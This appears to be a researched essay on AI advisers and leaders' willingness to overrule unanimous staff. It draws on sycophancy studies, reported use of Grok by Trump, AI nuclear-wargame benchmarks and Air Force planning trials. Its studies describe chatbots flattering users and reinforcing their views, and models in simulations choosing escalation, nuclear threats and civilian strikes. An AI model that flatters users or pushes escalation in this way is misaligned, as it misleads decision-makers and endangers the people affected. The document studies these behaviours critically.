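The best-known study of sycophantic advice, the Stanford-led *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases in which the community had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

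The team then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

An exploratory finding was that the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. This is especially relevant to a crisis, where the other person is the president's adversary. Kennedy resisted the Joint Chiefs mainly because of how he expected Moscow to respond in Berlin, and a chatbot that focused on his own reasoning would have given him less help in judging that. But a quarrel with a friend is very different from a missile crisis, and a president's advisers can answer back, which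 nobody in the experiment did.

Evidence from politics is a little closer to a leader's situation. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a chatbot that challenged them did the reverse. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. A leader who distrusts the staff could easily make the same mistake and see a sycophantic chatbot as the only neutral adviser.

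A chatbot can have this effect while saying only true things. In a classic puzzle, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and try to find the rule. Someone who guesses "numbers that rise by two" and sees only examples that fit, such as 8, 10, 12, will grow more confident even if the rule is "even numbers". *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gave 557 people a version of this task with different kinds of AI feedback. An ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence and hindered their discovery of the rule about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. Participants who saw examples drawn without regard to their guess found the rule about five times as often. Similarly, a president who asks only for signs that the neighbour is bluffing could receive a list of true facts and become more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

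### What a chatbot's support is worth

In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, the economists Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI adviser that has more information than the user and whose objective is both to be accurate and to make the user feel well off. According to their summary, reproduced by the Living Library, the system tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who expect the tilt can correct for its predictable part, but they still learn less because the answers depend less on the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt treat advice that was adjusted to please them as evidence about the facts.

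In the earlier calculation for the hypothetical crisis, the president ended up at even odds because five advisers repeating one source favoured the strike and the president's own study pointed against it. Suppose the president then tells a chatbot about those doubts. A sycophantic chatbot might support them 95% of the time when they are correct and 85% of the time when they are mistaken.

| The chatbot's answer | Chance the strike is right, if the chatbot is independent and 70% accurate | Chance the strike is right, if the chatbot is sycophantic |
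|---|---|---|
| Supports the president's doubts | 30% | 47% |
| Supports the strike | 70% | 75% |

Support from the sycophantic chatbot hardly changes the odds that the strike is right. If waiting wrongly would do one and a half times as much harm as striking wrongly, the president should overrule the advisers only when the chance that the strike is right falls below 40%. A president who treats the chatbot's support as independent evidence puts that chance at 30% and overrules them, while one who knows the chatbot is sycophantic puts it at 47% and follows them.

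The last row is less obvious. Disagreement from a sycophantic chatbot is slightly more informative than disagreement from an independent one, because sycophantic chatbots disagree so rarely. A president should therefore pay attention when one objects.

### Yarhi-Milo and Bryson on presidents and AI

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Columbia University, warns in a TIME essay, *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), that AI may amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". A leader who overrules the staff on a hunch usually knows that it is a hunch, but may mistake it for analysis once a chatbot has written it up with headings and historical parallels.

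Yarhi-Milo's earlier research helps explain why leaders and staff start from different assumptions. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), she studied how British leaders judged Nazi Germany before the Second World War and how American presidents judged the Soviet Union late in the Cold War. Leaders relied heavily on vivid personal impressions, especially from meetings with their opponents, while intelligence organisations concentrated on military capabilities. Neville Chamberlain, for example, came back from meeting Hitler in September 1938 with the impression that Hitler would keep his word. A chatbot given only a description of the meeting would have had little to go on except that impression.

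Essays and historical cases like these make the danger plausible, but they don't measure how often it occurs. Many leaders have also found human courtiers who would repeat their assumptions. AI could make such support easier to get and harder to recognise, since a chatbot, unlike a courtier, appears to have no motives.

In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026), Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics and governance, answers a journalist who asked how to tell whether a president remains in control or is merely endorsing a machine's conclusion. She replied that there is no simple way to monitor good use, and that the more powerful people are, the more they need a network around them that holds them to account. On this view, a president who has escaped such a network is dangerous whether or not they use a chatbot.

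Bryson also advises leaders to disclose where their claims come from so that others can check them, and not to assume that the sources a chatbot cites are the ones that produced its answer. When she can't easily get what she wants from one model, she tries several independent ones, preferably from different countries. This could expose an error specific to one company's models, although models from different companies often make the same mistakes. It would not reveal that the models were echoing the user's view if the user asked them all the same leading question.

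### Trump, Grok and Venezuela

The most prominent report of a leader privately asking an AI for its opinion concerns President Trump. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME profile published on 1 October, describes a secret meeting with Elon Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025. According to a passage quoted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026), Trump spent hours asking Musk's chatbot, Grok, about his presidency and legacy. He also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. He was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he alleged were smuggling drugs.

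An official who was present told TIME that Grok described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and predicted that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. US forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, and TIME reported celebrations in the streets. According to officials, Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious". TIME named none of these officials and, according to Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026), printed no response about the exchange from the White House, Musk or xAI.

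According to Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026), there is no evidence that the answer directly influenced Trump's decision. The reports also do not show that his advisers opposed the operation, so this is not a known case of a leader overruling his advisers.

It isn't clearly a case of sycophancy either. Maduro's unpopularity was well documented, and an honest analyst might have given much the same answer. The answer was also too vague to test Grok's judgement, since many people can celebrate a leader's fall while the country slides into disorder. Trump's reported conclusion is more worrying, because one easy forecast that came true is a poor reason to call an adviser ingenious. A leader who believes an adviser is ingenious may give its next answer more weight than it deserves.

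### The dispute over the records

A record of the conversation would show how Trump worded his question, which matters as much as the answer in judging whether the AI merely repeated his own view. Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees, wrote to Trump on 28 October to demand that he preserve his prompts and the replies. They also requested a briefing by 11 November (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*).

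In a letter, House Judiciary Committee Democrats accused Trump of consulting Grok but not Congress before using force. They also warned that unsecured chatbots could expose military plans and that designers can tune chatbots to serve their own interests. They noted that Musk has large business interests in China, which was a close ally of Maduro. The letter is partisan and overstates the evidence that Grok influenced Trump. Its concern about designers' interests does not depend on that influence, however, because a leader who uses a private chatbot to escape the biases of staff becomes exposed to those of its owner.

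A White House official replied that it "preserves all required records in accordance with the law", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*. The law's requirements are in dispute. The Presidential Records Act makes a president's official records public property, but the Justice Department issued a memorandum declaring the act unconstitutional. Historians and the watchdog group American Oversight sued in response, according to the American Historical Association's *AHA Files Lawsuit to Defend the Presidential Records Act*. A court blocked the administration's policy and the government appealed, according to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026). Appeal judges pressed the administration's lawyer hard on the limits of its claim, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions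 Trump Records Ownership Claim*.

The Democrats' victory in the November midterms strengthened the demand. News Made Clear's *Democrats ask Trump agencies to preserve records as White House disputes demands* (2026) reported on 20 November that Raskin had sent wider preservation requests to federal agencies and that the White House contested his authority to do so. One drawback of keeping such records is that a president who expects Congress to read every prompt may not admit any doubts to a chatbot. But without them, an inquiry would have to rely on the memories of whoever was in the room.

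### More overruling, or better overruling?

In the earlier example, leaders each receive 100 unanimous recommendations, 80 of them sound. Suppose one leader feels uneasy about 24 of the sound recommendations and 12 of the 20 unsound ones, and follows the advisers unless a second opinion supports that unease.

| Second opinion | Sound advice overruled | Unsound advice overruled | Right choices out of 100 |
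|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| A chatbot that always agrees with the leader | 24 | 12 | 68 |
| An independent adviser who is right 70% of the time | 7 | 8 | 81 |
| An independent adviser who is right 80% of the time | 5 | 10 | 85 |

The leader's instincts in this example are fairly good, since unease is twice as likely when the advice is unsound. But overruling the advisers at every moment of unease leads to worse decisions, because most of the advice is sound, so most of the unease is a false alarm. An independent second opinion improves on following the advisers only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time.

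Researchers could test for an echo by asking participants to play leaders who receive unanimous recommendations, some of them wrong, and can consult a chatbot. For half the participants, the chatbot would receive the question in the leader's own words. For the rest, it would receive a neutral version written by someone who did not know the leader's view. If the first group overruled correct recommendations more often than the second, the difference would measure the harm done by the echo.

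Business leaders sometimes bring AI advice to a meeting with a human adviser. In the opinion piece *AI cannot take responsibility for bad leadership*, sales consultant Yahnite (2026) recalls a chief executive who arrived with a chatbot's recommendation for one software product when Yahnite favoured another. Yahnite thought the chatbot had overlooked the company's budget and needs. She may be right, but she was defending her own advice and her profession, and the chief executive might tell the story differently.

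### Which leaders would change their behaviour?

Leaders who lack confidence seem most likely to benefit from an ally. They may already suspect that their advisers are wrong, and a little more certainty might be enough to change their decision. Egorov and Sonin's model supports this, because the distortion is worst when what people want conflicts with what they believe, as when a president wants to wait but fears that the generals are right.

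However, research on wording has found that AI is less sycophantic when users ask real questions than when they state their views with conviction. Hesitant leaders are more likely to ask such questions, so the strongest agreement will go to confident leaders, who need it least to overrule their advisers. Kelly See and colleagues (2011), in *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy*, found that people with more power were more confident in their judgements and took less advice, which made them less accurate. For a leader who already dismisses the staff, AI may supply a justification without changing the decision.

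An anecdote about Trump shows how easily observers can confuse a chatbot's influence with the effect of a leader's own experience. Raw Story's *'Hard to convince him to do anything'* (2026) describes aides showing him polling on public anxiety about AI, which he did not seem to care about. The article attributes this to his use of Grok. But the aide it quotes attributes it to his long experience of causing outrage and seeing critics return to him, and doesn't mention a chatbot.

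The leaders most open to change may therefore be those in between, who hold a fairly firm view but don't yet feel able to act on it alone. A sycophantic chatbot can give them confidence, but it can't give them political cover by defending the decision in parliament or calming the army, so a weak leader might be fully persuaded and still give way to advisers.

Egorov and Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* argues that autocrats who fear betrayal choose mediocre but loyal subordinates, because a competent adviser is better placed to join a successful plot. Their *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023) adds that repression makes losing power more dangerous, so rulers value loyalty even more and make worse decisions. An AI adviser might give such a ruler competent advice, but its builders could still betray him. If he made them prove their loyalty through the system's answers, it would tell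 him what he wanted to hear.

### A second opinion that the staff do not control

The case for a private AI adviser starts from leaders' heavy dependence on the staff who brief them. Staff who control the analysis can make their preferred plan look like the only serious one. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues from the history of imperial China that AI could deepen this dependence, as administrators and their systems gradually hollow out the ruler's authority and failures become harder for the public to see.

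In Qing China, selected officials could send secret memorials straight to the emperor, bypassing the bureaucracy that normally filtered his papers. An AI adviser could also give a modern leader a way around the bureaucracy, and it might help most in small countries whose leaders have few experts to call on. Before the 2007 surge in Iraq, President Bush could draw on a detailed plan by a retired general and a military historian outside the chain of command. Most leaders don't have such experts on hand, but a chatbot could draft a rough plan in minutes, leaving the leader time to ask the advisers about it.

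A good second opinion can also stop a leader from overruling sound advice. If the president in the hypothetical crisis asked a chatbot for the best case against waiting, it might explain the danger more frankly than a general trying not to sound like a warmonger. The president could then follow the consensus because the argument was convincing, rather than only because many people supported it.

These benefits depend on the chatbot being independent of the staff as well as the leader. If the president's chatbot runs on the same model that ranked the options in the briefing, it may only repeat that ranking.

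Access to evidence is a harder problem. A chatbot that reads only the twelve-page briefing can check its logic, but it would need the raw intelligence to discover the missing report about the military exercise. A president who pasted secret documents into a commercial chatbot would create the security risk that Raskin and Garcia described. If the system were on the government's secret network instead, the officials whose work the president wanted to check would probably control it.

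## What have wargames with AI shown?

Wargames come closer than most methods to showing how a leader would treat AI advice in a crisis, because players must choose under pressure and then face the other side's reply. But most wargames with AI have had no human leader. Researchers have mainly tested what language models choose on their own. In a few exercises, people and AI systems handled the same crisis, but the published accounts contain little information about whether anyone rejected the AI's advice.

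### What models recommend

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested several models on 400 scenarios and more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs designed by international relations scholars. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports that some widely used models were much more likely than others to recommend escalation. All of the models leaned strongly toward cooperation, especially for the United States and Britain, and all were more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China.

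CSIS and the company Scale AI later built a second test, on nuclear policy. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, changing which country the model advised and sometimes adding sentences that stressed the danger or mentioned a nuclear strike. Each model answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, with the options in a new random order each time, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

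In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear weapons. They chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers but nuclear threats much more often. Nuclear threats and use together made up 8% of answers from ERNIE and 23% from GLM. Both models are Chinese, so country of origin doesn't explain the gap.

How far the models agreed depended on the question:

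| Decision | Pairs of models that differed significantly, out of 28 | Prompts on which a model gave the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|
| How far to escalate in a crisis | 27 | 43% |
| Whether to cooperate on arms control | 10 | 65% |
| How strongly to oppose another state's nuclear programme | 5 | 63% |
| Whether to seek nuclear weapons | 0 | 99% |

If a South Korean president asked all eight models whether to build a nuclear bomb, they would almost unanimously advise against it, but they would give conflicting advice on how to respond to an attack. The test has no correct answers to compare against, so it cannot show whether the models agree because the advice is sound or because they share a bias.

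The models' inconsistency on crisis questions also complicates the worry about shared sources, because ministries that share a model may get different advice, unlike ministries that read the same document. If five ministries asked the same model an identical crisis question, all five answers would match only 43% of the time. On 24% of the prompts, some answers included a nuclear option and others did not. But a staff officer who asks only once won't see this variation and may assume the model would always give the same answer.

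The advice also varied with the country being advised. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This seems to conflict with the earlier CSIS finding that models were readier to recommend escalation to Western powers. But the two tests used different models, and the earlier test counted escalation of any kind, while the later one counted nuclear threats and use. Jensen and colleagues also caution that some of the variation may be sound strategy, because countries such as Pakistan threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

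Fixed menus leave out some of what a model would suggest. When the researchers reran a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. The original menu had offered only cooperation or refusal. In the hypothetical crisis, a planning system that must rank "strike now", "strike tomorrow" and "do nothing" could likewise leave out the option a president most needs.

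### Models as national leaders

Games played over many turns can show how advice changes as a crisis develops, which a single question cannot. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

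The models behaved differently. Claude escalated steadily but never started an all-out nuclear war. Gemini was erratic and deliberately chose one. GPT-5.2 was passive until it faced a deadline. It crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may account for part of the change. Still, a president with forty minutes to decide should want to know whether an adviser that counsels patience in a slow crisis would also do so under time pressure.

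None of the three models ever chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender, even when it was losing. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to the starting position, in 6.9% of choices. Kennedy's promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey was a concession, and most of his advisers opposed it. A model that advised the way these models played would probably have sided with those advisers.

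*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) found similarly large differences between models in 90 simulated conflicts. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Drinkall concludes that when an armed force picks a model, it also picks a level of legal and moral risk. In the hypothetical crisis, an official who bought the planning software years earlier may have made that choice without knowing it.

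The results of these games may depend as much on the rules as on the models. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the players describe their moves freely, whereas Payne's models chose from a menu, so they do not know which difference from Payne's games mattered.

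(League and Dawson cite Payne as finding tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. Payne's paper ties that number to nuclear signalling by both sides, which includes alerts and threats, as does King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026).)

Other researchers, including Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom League and Dawson quote, look for the cause in the text that models learn from. Panda and Reddie argue that writing on nuclear strategy covers coercion at length and backing down much less. That would make a model lean towards escalation whoever uses it. League and Dawson instead attribute the lean to the request, which would mean that a staff officer could change it by changing the goal. The same model might produce a strike plan when asked "How do we eliminate the launchers?" and a plan for waiting when asked "How do we get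 through this week without a war?"

### Experts and simulated experts

None of these tests shows whether people would have chosen differently. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine*. They gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a crisis near Taiwan in which Chinese militia boats surround an American carrier group. The teams advised the president on rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, and then on how to respond after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams discussing the same crisis, with 80 games for each set-up.

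Out of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were no closer to the experts. The disagreements also mattered more than the count suggests, because GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels. It became more likely to do so when the instructions included the president's three priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis.

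In the simulated discussions, the characters made short statements and rarely disagreed, a pattern that Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". It persisted even when the researchers told the models that the players had to argue their way to an agreement. Describing every team member as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the team's choices. A leader who asked one of these models to simulate a debate among five advisers would have heard little disagreement.

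All three models are now several generations old. Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to produce better discussions, and the later models in Payne's games did play distinct characters. But Payne had separate models, or separate copies of the same model, play against each other, so his results do not show that a single newer model can produce real disagreement among the characters it invents.

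### Why a thousand runs do not remove a bias

AI wargames are easy to repeat. *The Prompt War* (2025), for instance, ran each description of a possible military intervention 100 times. Even the average of that many runs may not be close to the truth.

League and Dawson explain the mistake with a butcher who rests a thumb on the scale. Weighing the steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong answer. Repetition removes the random error, which differs from one weighing to the next, but not the error the thumb adds every time.

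Suppose that good advisers would recommend a strike in 30% of crises of a certain type, and a model recommends one in 50%. A researcher runs the model *n* times and uses the share of strike recommendations as an estimate of how often a strike is good advice. The expected squared error is

*b*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

where *p* is the model's own rate (0.5) and *b* is its bias (0.2). Taking square roots, the typical error is 54 percentage points after one run, 21 after a hundred and 20 after ten thousand. No number of further runs would bring it below 20.

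The same is true for a leader's staff. An officer might ask a model for its recommendation fifty times and report that it favoured a strike in forty. That count shows how the model tends to answer, but it may reveal very little about the launchers. Consulting other models helps only to the extent that their biases differ, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

To detect a model's bias, someone has to compare the model with an outside standard. League and Dawson suggest human play, historical cases and problems with a mathematical solution. Historical cases are of limited use because a model may recite what happened instead of reasoning about it. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

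### People and AI in the same crisis

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in December 2023. In the game, a disabled American destroyer drifts near Taiwan and Chinese vessels block its rescue. Nine people, several of them former senior officials, played the deputies who prepare decisions for the president. GPT-4 separately played the same nine roles in the same crisis. A human team playing China responded separately to each group's moves over three turns of about forty minutes.

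The human council was more aggressive. It threatened force, launched cyber attacks, imposed sweeping sanctions and sent warships to escort merchant vessels. The AI council mostly chose diplomacy and defence. China backed down against the human council, but against the AI council it seized two outlying islands and prepared to invade Taiwan.

This is weak evidence that caution fails. The institute played the game once, and the team playing China was American. That team was not fully separated from the human council, and conversations during the council's meetings may have shaped the team's view of how determined the council was. The AI council was also not always dovish. In the last turn, it prepared to respond rapidly if China moved on the islands, which the human council had judged indefensible.

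The more useful finding for a leader is that GPT-4 proposed options the human council had not considered: evacuation plans, humanitarian preparations and a campaign against Chinese propaganda. Afterwards the players said they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had raised them. This supports the hopeful view that AI can show leaders more options. But these ideas were all compatible with the council's existing plan, and a president who doubts a strike needs an option that could replace it.

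The players received no advice from the AI, so they had none to reject. The organisers also assumed that the president would approve whatever each council recommended. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, the president was also scripted, and used the new weapon regardless of what the players advised. In both games, people advised the president but nobody played that role.

George Mason's second game reversed the roles. In November 2025, 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played against ChatGPT, which acted as Russia, in a dispute over a drilling platform near the Norwegian islands of Svalbard. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the AI kept up steady pressure short of open war. It invented a legal claim to the area, cut energy exports and staged media footage. It never made a direct nuclear threat, and experts on Russia found it too logical to be a convincing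 Kremlin.

Wolfe gives two likely reasons. The organisers had built a penalty for escalation into the instructions, and models trained on a broad range of text tend towards "rationalized, consensus-style outputs". Panda and Reddie blame training text for the opposite behaviour. Both accounts of training text could be partly true, but neither can explain by itself why AI players threatened nuclear war so freely in Payne's games and never did in Wolfe's. Differences in the instructions are an obvious possible explanation.

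The AI in the Arctic game broke up a consensus, although it wasn't advising anyone. After it responded to a Norwegian boarding attempt with its staged footage and a complaint to the United Nations, some attachés wanted to press on and others urged restraint. An adviser who could show a president the enemy's most awkward reply might similarly divide five people who all favour a strike.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution and took part in Lamparth and colleagues' study, has continued to run the carrier game with human players. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, she put the total at about 300 players and said the early results showed that "in general, people don't trust the AI." Players hedged and kept a person in control even when that was less efficient. However, they were judging an AI weapon, and someone who would never let software fire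 a missile might still accept its summary of the intelligence.

Schneider also described two American games from 1964 that suggest better analysis may not change leaders' minds. The players included Curtis LeMay, Maxwell Taylor, McGeorge Bundy and John McCone, all of whom had argued over Cuba two years before. The games suggested, correctly, that a war in Vietnam would be long and expensive and that gradual escalation would not work. The players went on to recommend the same policies they had seen fail in the games.

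### The Air Force experiments

The US Air Force has gone furthest in showing AI-generated plans to people who might use them. In a series of experiments in Las Vegas in 2025, software companies built tools that propose courses of action, and military operators worked with the tools or competed against them.

The summer experiment involved matching weapons to targets. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes a general involved in it as saying that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's options would not have worked. For example, it might pair a target with a heat-seeking weapon without allowing for cloud. The official account, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, was more positive. It reports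 that the software was about as accurate as people, and that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

That is about 300 solutions per problem. No commander can read that many, so a person, or more likely another piece of software, has to choose the few that the commander sees. Having many options gives a leader an alternative to consider only if that selection includes different kinds of plans, such as waiting, and not just the best-scoring versions of a strike.

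In September the operators planned more complex operations. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account, reports that the AI tools took under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training does not usually cover this type of scenario, so the people probably did worse than they would have in a familiar one.

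These results are impressive, and an officer who rejected the best tool's plans on principle would usually be wrong. But "viable" means that a plan would work as a military operation, so the strike on the launchers in the hypothetical crisis could be viable and still be a terrible idea.

The operators must have set aside some of the advice, since one lieutenant described certain outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave a good starting point. Several came to trust the tools more as the experiment went on. None of these accounts gives a rejection rate or shows whether operators rejected the bad plans more often than the good ones. The Air Force planned a further series for 2026, but no results from it seem to be public. The clearest refusal on record comes from earlier tests of AI assistants in fighter jets. The War Zone reports that a pilot switched the assistant off because he was convinced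 it would endanger him.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published game found so far randomly varies AI support for a leader who faces unanimous advisers. Kahn and colleagues randomised the advice that cadets received, and Anthropic's researchers did the same with analysts, but neither study included a group of human advisers. In the closest proposal, Jaffer and Jones suggest matching two human councils, one with an AI assistant and one without. That would show whether AI changes what advisers recommend, but not whether a president can refuse them.

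Cost is one obstacle. *The Prompt War* argues that games mixing people and AI cannot be run often enough to isolate what drives the AI's decisions. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, is more hopeful. He calls for simplified games that researchers can repeat dozens or hundreds of times, varying one thing at a time, such as whether players have AI decision support.

In the missing experiment, each player could act as president and decide alone. The players would be people who have held positions of responsibility, such as former ministers, ambassadors and generals. Five actors would play the advisers from scripts, and all five would recommend the same course in every scenario. The player would receive a briefing and have forty minutes, with the option to question the advisers and ask for documents from a larger file.

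The consensus is wrong in half the scenarios. An independent panel decides which ones by studying each complete file without time pressure, and the researchers keep only the scenarios on which nearly all the panel agrees. Advice is wrong if it contradicts the panel's judgement, whatever happens later in the story, so that the experiment doesn't reward lucky guesses. Every file should also contain some evidence that seems to conflict with the advice, such as a report of a military exercise, and that proves important in some scenarios and harmless in others. If only bad advice came with such evidence, players would soon learn to overrule the advice whenever they found some.

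The advisers should recommend force in half the scenarios of each type and restraint in the other half. League and Dawson point out that games encourage players to act, so a player who overrules five advisers recommending restraint may just be bored. Varying the advice would help researchers distinguish a real change in willingness to overrule from this pressure to act and from any tendency of the AI to favor force.

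The researchers then assign each player at random to one of three conditions:

- **No AI.** People write the whole briefing.
- **AI joins the consensus.** The briefing includes an AI system's assessment, which supports the advisers.
- **AI argues against it.** The AI system presents the best honest case against the advisers, whether they are right or wrong.

The AI in the last condition always objects, so players can learn only from the content of its objections, not from the fact that it objects. The researchers should generate the AI's text in advance and show every player the same version, since models' answers to the same question often vary. The briefings should also be equally long, so that players in the first condition don't have more time to think. A larger study could add a human analyst who presents the same objections word for word, to test whether it matters that they come from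 a machine.

The two main outcomes are how often players correctly overrule wrong advice and how often they mistakenly overrule sound advice. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Condition | Wrong advice overruled | Sound advice overruled | Right decisions if half the advice is sound | Right decisions if 80% of it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30% | 10% | 60% | 78% |
| AI joins the consensus | 18% | 6% | 56% | 79% |
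| AI argues against it | 55% | 25% | 65% | 71% |

With these results, the pessimists would be right that a consensus is harder to overrule when AI supports it. Players with an AI system on the advisers' side would catch 18% of the bad recommendations instead of 30%. They would also mistakenly reject fewer good ones.

Which condition is best depends on how often advisers are right. In the experiment, where half the advice is wrong, players make the most right decisions with the AI that argues against the consensus. If real advisers are right 80% of the time, players would make the fewest right decisions with that AI, because it would too often talk them out of sound advice.

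The stakes can reverse the ranking again. Let *A* be the harm from following wrong advice and *B* the harm from rejecting sound advice, as in the earlier calculation. If 80% of the advice is sound, the arguing AI stops leaders from following wrong advice in 5 of every 100 decisions (25% of 20) but makes them reject sound advice in 12 (15% of 80). It is therefore better than no AI if 5*A* is greater than 12*B*, that is, if *A* is more than 2.4 times *B*. A president might well accept that trade when deciding whether to start a war, but might not when deciding on a naval patrol.

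Psychologists have a standard way to separate skill from mere willingness:

*d*′ = *z*(wrong advice overruled) − *z*(sound advice overruled)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A player who overrules good and bad advice equally often has a *d*′ of zero. In the table, *d*′ is 0.76 without AI, 0.64 when the AI joins the consensus and 0.80 when it argues against it. Because these values are close, the AI has mostly changed how ready players are to overrule and hardly changed how well they choose when to do it. If the AI that argues against the consensus raised correct overrulings to 55% and left mistaken ones at 10%, *d*′ would be 1.41. With mostly sound advice, players would then decide correctly 83% of the time, compared with 80% if they always followed the advice.

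The experiment would be large but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 18%, researchers would need about 200 decisions on wrong advice in each condition. If each player took four scenarios, two with wrong advice, that would require about 100 players per condition and 300 in all, or somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Schneider's game reached about that many players in two or three years. Players who catch one mistake may distrust all later advice, so the researchers should also analyse the first scenario separately.

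Panda and Reddie write in War on the Rocks that a debrief is essential because it brings out the reasoning behind players' choices. But the analysts in Anthropic's trial seldom mentioned the agent that had influenced them, so researchers should also record which documents each player opened and what questions they asked.

Blame is the hardest thing to reproduce in a wargame. A player who overrules five advisers risks nothing worse than embarrassment. The organisers could increase the pressure a little by making every player defend the decision afterwards before a mock inquiry, where former legislators ask the questions and have the AI's recommendation in front of them.

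## Has built-in dissent worked among human advisers?

In 1587 the Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate to argue against each proposed saint. It abolished the traditional post in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The devil's advocate offered *assigned dissent*, objections made because the job requires them, while Hitchens offered *authentic dissent*, objections from a person who holds the minority view.

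### Groupthink

Irving Janis, an American psychologist, asked how the able men around President Kennedy could have approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. In his 1971 essay *Groupthink*, he blamed a way of thinking in which members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop judging the alternatives realistically. He listed eight symptoms. The group feels invulnerable, believes in its own morality, explains away warnings and holds crude stereotypes of the enemy. Its members put pressure on doubters, censor themselves, take silence for agreement and act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader.

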